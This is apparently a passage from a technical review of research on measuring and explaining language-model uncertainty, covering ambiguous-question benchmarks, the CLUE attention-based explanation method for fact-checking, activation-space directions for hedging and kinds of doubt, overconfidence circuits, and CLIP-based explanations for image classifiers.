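The versions share a subject and produce answers of similar length, so differences in uncertainty are more likely to come from the intended source. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students checked every one, using web searches to verify the single answers. GPT-5 did worst at writing ambiguous questions, often removing too much or too little of the question. Of its 592 ambiguous drafts, the students edited 218 and rejected 26.

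The researchers then tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models. They scored each measure by how much it helped to filter out bad answers, where 0 is no better than random filtering and 1 is perfect. An answer to an ambiguous question counted as bad unless the model asked for clarification. The table shows the scores for one measure from each of four families, averaged over the models.

| What the measure uses | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
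|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (sequence probability) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between samples (graph Laplacian) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Both (semantic density) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| The model's stated probability | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All the families of measures do worse when there is a source of uncertainty besides missing knowledge, but they fail in opposite directions. Several right answers make the uncertainty look too high. If a model knows four right answers and considers them equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.25, so a measure based on token probabilities overstates the uncertainty. A measure based on agreement does the same when the samples name different answers. The performance of stated probabilities drops most on average. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were by far the best measure for questions with one right answer, at 0.86, but fell to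 0.30 for questions with several.

Ambiguity makes uncertainty scores too low. None of the five models asked for clarification in more than 3.5% of cases. They usually chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for questions they got wrong. In a smaller test on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, all five applicable measures also performed worse when the researchers added either source of uncertainty. Ambiguous questions reduced the performance of stated probabilities comparatively little. For GPT-5.4, the performance score fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

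These failures affect Nan and colleagues' method before the second model receives any input. An ambiguous question that a model always interprets in the same way has low entropy, so the filter discards it. A question with several right answers can pass the filter even if the model has learned them all, and then neither "question ambiguity" nor "knowledge gap" describes it correctly.

Goloburda and colleagues tested only numerical measures, but researchers could also use their dataset to test written diagnoses. If a second model called the version of a question with one right answer ambiguous, it would be wrong, however convincing its explanation. A correct label would be weaker evidence that the model can diagnose uncertainty from the answers, because it might have noticed the missing detail in the question instead.

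## Explaining uncertainty by pointing to conflicts in the evidence

An automated fact-checker gives a language model a claim and some passages about it, and the model decides whether the passages support the claim. If the model is uncertain, the reason may be in the passages, where a user can check it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the claim that Winston Churchill said "A pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity". In one passage the speaker is Churchill, and in another it is a Reverend F. W. Cole of Cardiff. From an explanation that points out the two names, the user can see that the next step is to look for the earliest printed source.

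*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE (Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations), a method for explaining a model's uncertainty by pointing to conflicts in the evidence. Diagnosing a model from its sampled answers requires only its output, but CLUE also uses the model's internal attention weights, so it works only on open models.

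### From a claim to an explanation

CLUE starts with a claim $C$ and two passages of evidence, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The model's verdict can be that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The method has four steps.

1. Measure the uncertainty. The program converts the model's scores for the three verdicts into probabilities and computes their predictive entropy, $u(X)$. This takes a single run of the model.
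2. Find linked pieces of text. A language model processes each token by drawing on other tokens, and its attention heads determine how much weight each of them gets. CLUE takes the head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict. If $A_{pq}$ is the weight that token $p$ gives to token $q$, the link between a token in one text and a token in another has the strength $a'_{pq} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{pq} + A_{qp})$. A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a span. Each pair of spans gets a score based on the average strength of its links. The program does this for the claim and each passage, and for the two passages.
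3. Label the pairs. GPT-4o reads the claim and both passages, and labels each pair of spans as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Write the explanation. The three highest-scoring pairs go into a prompt with three worked examples. The original model states its verdict and then explains how each pair affects its certainty.

In a second version of CLUE, the program also steers the model's attention while it writes. To choose where to intervene, the researchers switched off each attention head in turn on 300 examples and kept the 100 heads that changed the entropy most. In these heads, the program multiplies the attention to every token outside the three pairs by 0.01 and rescales the result:

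$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{Z_i} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } j \text{ is in a selected span} \\ 0.01 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Z_i$ makes the new weights add up to 1. If a token gave 20% of its attention to the selected spans, steering raises this share to 96%.

Neither version requires any training. With Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, finding and labelling the pairs added about 2 seconds to the 15 seconds the model took to write an explanation.

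### The windmill claim

Warren and colleagues applied CLUE, with the same Qwen model, to the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Users saw the verdict "False" and a certainty of 31%.

The first passage comes from a fact-check of an internet meme that had cut short a professor's words. In the full quotation, a badly placed windmill may never repay the energy, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The second passage rejects the claim outright, because making a turbine does not take more energy than the turbine produces in its lifetime. CLUE's explanation consists of three points:

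| From the claim | From the first passage | Stated effect on the certainty of "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Windmills never generate enough energy | The headline, which denies that a professor said so | Increases it |
| "never generate as much energy as was invested" | "will 'never generate' the energy invested" | Reduces it |
| "invested in building" | "expended to" | Reduces it |

The second row is misleading because its fragment comes from the same headline as the first row but leaves out the opening "No, a professor didn't say", so a rejection of the idea looks like support for it. The third row only matches two phrases with similar meanings, which is no reason to believe or doubt the claim.

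The second passage does not appear, although it contradicts the claim most directly. CLUE ranks the pairs from all the texts together, so one passage can take all three places. In a separate test with three passages, Sun and colleagues instead took the strongest pair from each combination of texts, which prevents this.

A better reason for doubt might be the wording of the claim, which is that a windmill *could* fail to produce as much energy as was used to build it. According to the professor's full quotation, a badly placed one could, so the verdict depends on whether the claim is about some windmills or all of them. This may not be what made Qwen uncertain, but it would be easy to test by changing "a windmill could" to "every windmill will" and computing the entropy again.

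Two other explanations from the same study don't match their certainty scores. The model judged it true, with 35% certainty, that a scone can equal a third of a person's recommended daily calories, yet all three points in the explanation are reasons to be more certain. It judged it false, with 78% certainty, that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, yet all three points in that explanation are reasons for doubt. Someone who read only the explanations would probably guess that the scone verdict had the higher score. CLUE selects strongly linked pairs without checking whether they account for the level of uncertainty. Warren and colleagues also edited the explanations slightly by hand, so the texts are not purely the model's output.

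### What "31% certainty" means

If a model chooses between true and false, the verdict it favours must have a probability of at least 50%. With a third option, "not enough information", the minimum is 33.3%. The score of 31% and the 29% that users saw for a claim about footballers' armbands are below both minimums, so neither can be the probability of the verdict the model favours.

Warren and colleagues state that they measured uncertainty by entropy, and they give the same formula as CLUE. But entropy is not a percentage, and they do not explain how they converted it into one. The formula is the same in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the doctoral thesis of CLUE's first author, Jingyi Sun, which reprints the windmill example, again without a conversion. A common choice would be to divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1:

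$$\text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{u(X)}{\log K}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible verdicts. If this is what they did, we can work backwards from 31% to the probability of "False".

| Assumed meaning of 31% | Probability of "False" |
|---|---|
| Probability of the favoured verdict | Impossible |
| Rescaled entropy over three verdicts | Between 49% and 74% |
| Rescaled entropy over two verdicts | About 82% |

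So the model may have considered "False" much more likely than any other verdict. Users had no way to know this. Their instructions defined the score as confidence that the verdict is correct, with 99% meaning very high confidence and 1% very low. A user following them would take "False, 31%" to mean the verdict is probably wrong. If the score is a rescaled entropy, it should have a different name, or the system should show the probability of each verdict instead.

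### Testing explanations with inserted words

To find out whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues adapted an existing test of explanations for predictions. They call their version Entropy-CCT, where CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test. The program inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, and computes how far the entropy moves in either direction:

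$$\Delta u = |u(X) - u(X')|$$

Here $X$ is the original input and $X'$ the altered one. The program then checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. For example, it might change "a windmill" to "a purple windmill". A faithful explanation should mention "purple" if the word greatly changes the entropy and leave it out if it makes no difference.

The score is the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the explanation mentions the word. If $q$ is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention, the formula is

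$$r = \frac{\text{mean } \Delta u \text{ if mentioned} - \text{mean } \Delta u \text{ if not mentioned}}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta u}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 means the explanations mention influential words no more often than others. A negative score means they tend to mention the less influential words.

The researchers used two datasets. HealthVer pairs health claims with short extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking websites with longer texts from the web. They took 600 claims from each and made 12 insertions per claim, or 7,200 per dataset. Their baseline was a plain prompt that asked the model to identify the three most influential pairs itself and explain their effect.

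| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE did better than the plain prompt in all six settings, and steering improved it further each time. But on HealthVer, CLUE's scores are barely above zero. Even the best score in the table, 0.102, means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much words affect the entropy.

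The plain prompt's negative scores in the table also don't hold in every setting. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen three passages per HealthVer claim instead of two, the plain prompt scored 0.08 and CLUE with steering scored 0.13. With two passages and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the scores were 0.12 and 0.18. With two passages, the plain prompt therefore scored higher with the reasoning model than CLUE did with any of the three ordinary models. CLUE's lead over the plain prompt in these two tests was 0.05 to 0.06, about the same as for Qwen on HealthVer in the table. None of the models is large by current standards, and the 2026 thesis reprints the study without adding newer models.

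### How much is a correlation of 0.1?

Sun and colleagues interpret each 0.01 increase in these scores as a rise of about one percentage point in the chance that an explanation names a truly influential word. They say this rule requires roughly balanced groups. The average score rose from −0.094 with the plain prompt to 0.062 with steering, which they present as a gain of about 16 points that is "easily noticeable in qualitative inspection".

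We can test the rule by dividing the inserted words into a more influential half and a less influential half. If the correlation between belonging to the upper half and getting a mention is also $r$, the difference between the two halves' mention rates is $2r\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For the best score, 0.102, it depends on $q$ as follows:

| Share of all inserted words mentioned | Share mentioned, more influential half | Share mentioned, less influential half | Difference |
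|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 10.2 points |
| 10% | 13.1% | 6.9% | 6.1 points |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.9 points |

The rule works only in the first row, and even there it describes the difference between the halves. The chance that an explanation mentions an influential word is 55.1% instead of 50%, a gain of 5 points rather than 10. Sun and colleagues do not report how many inserted words the explanations mentioned. The explanations concentrate on a few short spans, so they probably missed most of the inserted words, and the lower rows are more realistic. The relative difference could still be substantial. In the last row, explanations mention influential words six times as often as the others.

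The statistical tests also overstate the significance of the results. Four of the six scores for CLUE with steering are significant at the 1% level, but the calculation treats all 7,200 insertions as independent, when each group of 12 shares a claim and its evidence. If each group contained only as much information as six independent insertions, Qwen's score of 0.033 on HealthVer would be only just significant at the 5% level. The three DRUID scores of about 0.1 would still be clearly significant.

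A more basic problem is that the test checks only whether an explanation mentions a word. An explanation that includes "purple" passes even if it wrongly describes the word as a reason for certainty. A positive score could also result from where the words were inserted. A word inserted into a decisive sentence is likely to affect the entropy more than one inserted into an irrelevant sentence, and CLUE is more likely to quote the decisive sentence, so the explanation would mention the right words without identifying what any of them did.

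The study's other automatic checks show that the models often ignored the pairs they received. Qwen with steering mentioned 44% of the supplied pairs on HealthVer, the highest share for any of the three ordinary models. OLMo without steering mentioned only 10%, and 83% of the pairs in its explanations were not among those supplied. The researchers also used a language-inference model to check whether each explanation implied the stated verdict. CLUE with steering passed this check in 68% to 85% of cases, compared with 53% to 74% for the plain prompt. This suggests better consistency, but a higher rate is not always better, because an explanation of uncertainty should also include the reasons against the verdict.

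### What twelve raters preferred

Sun and colleagues then recruited 12 people online to compare explanations written by Qwen for 40 claims. For each claim, the raters saw the evidence, the verdict, the certainty score and three neutrally named explanations: one from the plain prompt, one from CLUE and one from CLUE with steering. Each person ranked the explanations for ten claims on five criteria, with ties allowed, which gives 120 rankings per criterion.

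The paper reports that CLUE came first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset, and the plain prompt 24% to 34%. These percentages add up to about 100% for each criterion, so the figure for CLUE must combine both of its versions. The mean ranks in the appendix confirm this. A single version that came first for helpfulness 73% of the time would have a mean rank of at most 1.54, but the two versions have mean ranks of 1.89 and 1.87. Because two of the three options are versions of CLUE, it would come first 67% of the time if people ranked the explanations at random, so its lead is smaller than the reported percentages suggest.

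| Criterion | Either CLUE version first | Mean rank, plain prompt | Mean rank, CLUE | Mean rank, CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency | 72% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Non-redundancy | 76% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage | 72% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 68% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Lower ranks are better, so the raters preferred CLUE on average, but only slightly. Its 68% for overall quality is close to the 67% expected by chance. With 120 rankings, the standard error of such a percentage is about four points, so only the non-redundancy result is at least two standard errors above chance. On the HealthVer claims, the plain prompt and CLUE with steering had the same mean rank for overall quality.

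The raters also disagreed. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Sun and colleagues report 20 values, one for each criterion in each of four sets of claims, and 16 of them are below 0.1. They describe the agreement as moderate to low and attribute it to the difficulty of the task. A simpler interpretation is that the three explanations were about equally good. Ranking explanations does not show whether they help people make better decisions, which Warren and colleagues later tested with 208 participants.

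The paper also reports a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Steering produced the highest Entropy-CCT scores, but the raters ranked the version without steering slightly higher for overall quality. The mean ranks were 1.925 and 1.908, a difference equivalent to two of the 120 rankings changing by one place. The version with steering did better on helpfulness, non-redundancy and coverage. Other research has found that explanations can become less convincing as they become more faithful, but this study provides almost no evidence of this.

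### Attention, fragments and borrowed labels

Still, Sun and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the trade-off. Steering makes the model stick to the extracted spans, many of which are too short to make sense. The researchers inspected 150 pairs from HealthVer by hand. In 105, the spans were only two tokens long, and in 35, at least one span was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D", or just "is not". As the windmill explanation shows, a span that loses its negation can reverse the meaning of the evidence.

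Even if the spans were complete, attention might not identify causes. An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another in one head. It does not measure how the verdict would change without that link, and information can reach the verdict through many other heads. By the last layer, each token's representation also includes information from the tokens before it, so a strong link to the word "generate" may carry the content of the whole sentence. Sun and colleagues rely on earlier work in which such span pairs were faithful to the model's predictions. But they choose the head by its importance to the verdict, and what explains a verdict may not explain the uncertainty about it, as with the wolf that an image classifier labelled a Samoyed. CLUE ranks the heads by their effect on entropy only after it has chosen the spans, when it steers the writing.

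A direct test would be to delete or reword each span and compute the entropy again. If the entropy stays the same, the span does not belong in the explanation. Computing the entropy took 0.36 seconds per claim, so testing three pairs would add just over a second. Deletion can leave ungrammatical text that changes the entropy for other reasons, so replacing a span with a neutral phrase might work better.

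The labels raise a different problem, because GPT-4o decides whether two spans agree or disagree, but the explanation is about Qwen's uncertainty. If GPT-4o detected a contradiction that Qwen had not, the explanation would wrongly attribute Qwen's uncertainty to that contradiction. The researchers argue that the method remains transparent because GPT-4o labels the pairs only after CLUE has extracted them from the original model. That is true of the choice of spans, but the explanation also depends on GPT-4o's judgment of whether they conflict.

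GPT-4o also mislabelled 21 of the 150 pairs. Twelve of these were agreements that it called unrelated, typically because a span was incomplete, and 13 of the 21 ended up in the explanations. When Qwen labelled the pairs itself, its Entropy-CCT score fell from 0.102 to 0.076 on DRUID and from 0.033 to 0.025 on HealthVer. This small loss may be worth accepting, since the labels would then come from the model whose uncertainty they are meant to explain.

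### Doubt that does not come from a conflict

CLUE always selects three pairs of spans, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be uncertain because the evidence is insufficient, the model lacks knowledge, or the evidence contradicts what the model learned in training. If both passages gave the same wrong date for an event and the model had learned the right one, its uncertainty would be justified, but CLUE would present the passages' agreement as a reason for confidence.

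CLUE has trouble describing missing evidence because it works with pairs of spans already in the text. The full claim about Lagan Valley is that the area has little woodland, particularly ancient woodland, but neither passage contains data on ancient woodland there. CLUE's explanation treats one of the passages as supporting the whole claim. Warren and colleagues also had Qwen explain its verdict with an ordinary prompt, without extracted spans, and that explanation does mention the missing data. This observation is more useful to a fact-checker because it identifies what to look for next.

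## Reading uncertainty from a network's internal activations

CLUE uses attention weights to choose which pieces of evidence to discuss, but the model still writes the explanation. Another approach translates the network's internal activations into words, without prompting the model to explain its uncertainty. Both approaches work only on open models.

A model's activations can show uncertainty that its answers do not. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, but its internal state resembles states associated with uncertainty.

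Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results. On a set of expert-level questions, Gani and colleagues estimated the average confidence of the reasoning model QwQ-32B at 0.82 with a measure that uses its internal states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated sampling. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly.

### Directions in activation space

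A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which is often several thousand numbers long. Each layer updates the list, and the final version determines the probability of each possible next token. We can think of each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in this space.

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token. Just before it gives a hedged answer, its activations average (4, 3), and before an unhedged answer they average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection of an activation $h$ onto $r$ measures how far it lies in that direction:

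$$h \cdot r = 0.6\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2$$

The hedged average projects to 4.8 and the unhedged average to −0.2. A new question with the activation (2, 1) projects to 2.0, which is slightly closer to the unhedged average.

Researchers can also steer the model by changing the activation while it runs. Adding $2r$ would turn (2, 1) into (3.2, 2.6) and raise the projection to 4.0. If the model then hedges more, the direction influences its wording and is not just correlated with it.

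### Hedging as a direction

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model scored how much doubt the models' answers expressed. The researchers then took the average activation for the questions with the most doubtful answers and subtracted the average for the questions with the most confident answers.

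They did this for three collections of factual questions and got similar directions from the middle layers onward. Steering with the direction from one collection also changed how much doubt the models expressed on the other two. But expressed doubt did not reliably match the spread of the models' answers. For Llama, the correlation between expressed doubt and the entropy of sampled answers was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Google queries and 0.05 on PopQA.

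Ji and colleagues then tried to reduce this mismatch. When a detector flagged a likely error, they steered the model towards doubt. They steered it more strongly when its expressed doubt fell further below its entropy. The table shows the average results for Llama.

| Response | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% |
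| Refusal to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Confident errors fell by about ten percentage points, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. The scoring counted "I don't know" as an expression of doubt, so the direction reflects both refusing and hedging.

A comparison with random directions also weakens the TriviaQA result. Steering in a random direction reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as much as steering in the hedging direction, which reduced them to 19.0%. On the Google queries, the hedging direction was clearly better, reducing confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for a random direction.

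This direction controls how much doubt a model expresses, whatever the reason for the doubt. Ji and colleagues leave for future work the question of how models represent different causes of uncertainty.

### Four directions for different kinds of doubt

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information or knowledge), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It starts from individual words instead of hedged answers.

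1. Collect the words. They take 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty from published lists. A separate language model sorts both lists into the four categories. "Unclear", for example, goes under ambiguity and "contradictory" under conflicting evidence.
2. Turn each word into a direction. Using ordinary texts, they compute how a small change in an activation affects the model's later scores for every word in its vocabulary, on average. This gives a translation from activations to words, called the J-lens. In reverse, it gives the direction that raises a particular word's score fastest.
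3. Subtract certainty from uncertainty. In each category $c$, they average the directions of the uncertainty words ($\mu_c^+$) and of the certainty words ($\mu_c^-$). The difference, $\mu_c^+ - \mu_c^-$, leaves out whatever the two groups have in common.
4. Make the four directions perpendicular, so that they do not overlap.

The resulting directions are the basis vectors of the U-Space. Finding them requires no questions with known answers and no training.

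The U-Lens then scores each token the model generates. It projects the token's activation onto the four directions and rescales the four projections into a list $a$ of length 1. The score for category $c$ is

$$s_c = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{2a_c}\right)$$

If $a = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$, the scores are 1.78, 1.46, 0.69 and 0.69, so the first category gets 39% of the total. These shares show how the uncertainty is divided among the four kinds, but not how much there is. A token gets shares of 25% each whether it points equally towards all four kinds of uncertainty or equally away from them, towards certainty.

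The overall strength, $A = \sqrt{\sum_c s_c^2}$, distinguishes these two cases, with values of 2.63 and 0.63. But even $A$ doesn't reflect how large the original projections were. The rescaling removed that information, so an activation that barely aligns with the four directions can have as high an $A$ as one that aligns with them strongly.

Braun and colleagues score a whole answer by multiplying the value of $A$ at the token that ends the model's reasoning by the average predictive entropy of the reasoning.

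### Controlling for the length of an answer

Reasoning models tend to write more when they are wrong. Braun and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, and the median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the dataset. An uncertainty score could therefore predict errors just by tracking length. To control for this, the researchers sorted the responses into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group.

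| Score | All lengths together, average | Similar lengths, Gemma 4 31B | Similar lengths, Qwen3.5 27B | Similar lengths, Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Five runs, four with altered weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Entropy of ten sampled answers | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Average predictive entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Strength $A$ alone | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
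| U-Lens ($A$ times entropy) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Among responses of similar length, the U-Lens beat the best competing method by 0.02 to 0.05 on every model. Part of its success comes from ordinary entropy, which did better than $A$ alone on Qwen3.5. The U-Lens added less than a thousandth of a second per response, while sampling ten answers took at least 55 seconds.

It also avoids a weakness of classifiers trained on activations, which reached average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 on the kind of questions they were trained on, but only 0.60 to 0.69 on other datasets.

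An AUROC of about 0.7 is still modest. Yona and colleagues estimate that a model's confidence would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the model to avoid most of its errors by declining to answer, without giving up many correct answers.

### From four labels to a reason

These results show that the overall score helps to predict errors, but they do not show that the U-Lens identifies the right kind of uncertainty. Braun and colleagues illustrate the categories with examples but do not score them against labelled questions.

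Their best evidence for the categories comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. In one pair, both prompts describe a morning van and an evening van, but one uses "it" for the van that was three-quarters full, while the other names the morning van. The researchers wrote twelve pairs for each category, averaged the differences in Qwen3.5's activations and translated the result with the J-lens. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second among about 248,000 tokens. For missing information, the top tokens included Chinese and Russian expressions for "cannot" and "unable to".

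Qwen3.5 therefore seems to represent these problems differently, but the representations overlap. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, where 1 would mean they were identical. "Controversial" was among the top 15 tokens for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

Steering along the four U-Space directions could also make Qwen3.5 hesitate over simple questions. The directions can therefore cause doubt, but they may not be its cause when a question really is ambiguous.

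People may also disagree about which label is right. Braun and colleagues' example of general uncertainty is a request for the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8. No such triangle exists, because the two shorter sides add up to less than the third. The label "conflicting evidence" would describe the problem at least as well.

The only words in the U-Lens's output are the four labels, so a high score for ambiguity does not identify what is ambiguous. If the question is how many issues a biweekly newsletter has per year, someone reading the score still has to notice that "biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. Qwen3.5's answer mentions both meanings, so in this case it explains more than the label does.

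Translating the activations directly into words does not solve this. When Braun and colleagues applied the J-lens to the activation at the end of the reasoning, at most 0.1% of responses had any of the 61 uncertainty words among the top 15 tokens.

Researchers have also trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in full sentences. Such a model could in principle explain that "biweekly" has two meanings. But activations also contain information about the question, so the model might infer a plausible reason from the question alone, as a model that diagnoses sampled answers might.

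### Where inflated confidence comes from

Activations can also help explain why models express too much confidence. In an extreme case, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families stated more confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make it overconfident. They had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they replaced the answer in the conversation with the correct one and had the model rate its confidence again. They then estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the drop in cases where confidence fell sharply.

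A small number of parts, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect and were largely the same across three datasets. Removing 3,000 of Qwen's about 528,000 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of its preference for high ratings over low ones.

Steering the ten most important parts away from high confidence greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. A much simpler correction, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the share of correct answers, worked better in all four comparisons. It reduced Llama's error on PopQA to 0.01. The steering results are therefore more useful as evidence that these parts cause the high confidence ratings than as a way to correct them.

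Better calibration also did not always make the ratings more informative. For Llama, the steering strength with the lowest calibration error gave a Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness) of 0.161, compared with 0.146 at a slightly lower strength. At the higher strength, the ratings matched overall accuracy more closely but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

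The mismatch may arise because models represent stated confidence separately from the likelihood of being right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found the directions for calibration and stated confidence to be perpendicular. If so, moving an activation along one direction doesn't change its projection onto the other.

### Can a model observe its own uncertainty?

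A model's stated confidence, such as 70%, may be based on information about its internal state. It may instead be based on what an outsider could judge from the question, for example when the number is low because the question is about an obscure singer. Yona and colleagues argue that models could in principle report their uncertainty faithfully, because it depends only on their internal states. But models do poorly when asked directly to summarise their possible answers, so having the information does not mean they can report it.

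*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for self-observation. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The model processes the line break before it reaches the request. They replaced the model's activation at the line break with one from another question.

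Swapping in activations from a question with a low confidence rating lowered the model's rating for a confident answer, and the reverse swap raised its rating for a doubtful one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had a smaller effect. The model had therefore evaluated the answer before processing the request for a rating. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in ratings, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%.

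Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as an automatic self-evaluation. But steering the activation just before the answer, where the model chooses the first token, did not affect the rating. The evaluation seems to depend on the finished answer rather than on how the model chose it. A network also computes the same activations for an answer whether it has just written the answer or a user has pasted it in, so it might evaluate another model's answer in the same way.

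A control experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some opposing evidence. When asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen2.5 3B answered "architect". The researchers replaced such answers with four kinds of alternatives and measured the change in the model's preference for high ratings.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.5 |
| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.2 |
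| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.7 |
| Unrelated answer | Board game | −8.7 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the replacement was right or wrong. The parts that produced the rating were also mostly different from those that retrieve facts. The two lists of ten most important parts shared only three (an overlap score of 0.18).

These results show that stated confidence can be insensitive to the truth, but not that it is insensitive to the model's own uncertainty. A model that could detect which answer it favoured would also rate the replacements lower. The researchers had also selected cases in which the correct answer reduced confidence. In other cases it increased confidence, through different parts of the network.

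Neither study compares a model with an outsider. Researchers could do so directly with two equally capable models whose answers to the same questions vary by different amounts. Each model would predict how much its own answers and the other's will vary. If each predicted its own variation better than the other did, it would probably be using information that an outsider could not get from the question.

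## Using text to explain the uncertainty of image models

We can ask a language model why it is uncertain, but an image classifier outputs only a probability for each label, so any explanation in words has to come from somewhere else. When Roberts and colleagues extracted the visual concepts behind a dog classifier's uncertainty, a person had to look at the image patches and recognise a wolf's fur. A second model trained on both images and text could name these concepts automatically.

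### A shared space for images and words

The words usually come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) explains that CLIP is trained on batches of images and captions, and learns to match each image with its own caption. After training, the embedding of a photograph of a dog in snow is closer to the embedding of "a dog in snow" than to that of "a cat on a sofa".

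CLIP can therefore classify images by comparing them with the names of the labels. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, give the formula. If $z$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the embeddings of the labels, all scaled to length 1, the probability of label $j$ is

$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot t_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z \cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the closest label.

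Most image classifiers have never processed text. However, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map can often carry another vision model's activations into CLIP's space. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's activation for an image and $g(x)$ CLIP's embedding of the same image. They chose the matrix $W$ and the constant vector $b$ that minimise the average of

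$$\lVert W f(x) + b - g(x) \rVert^2$$

over the training photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection. This requires no captions, only the images and the two models.

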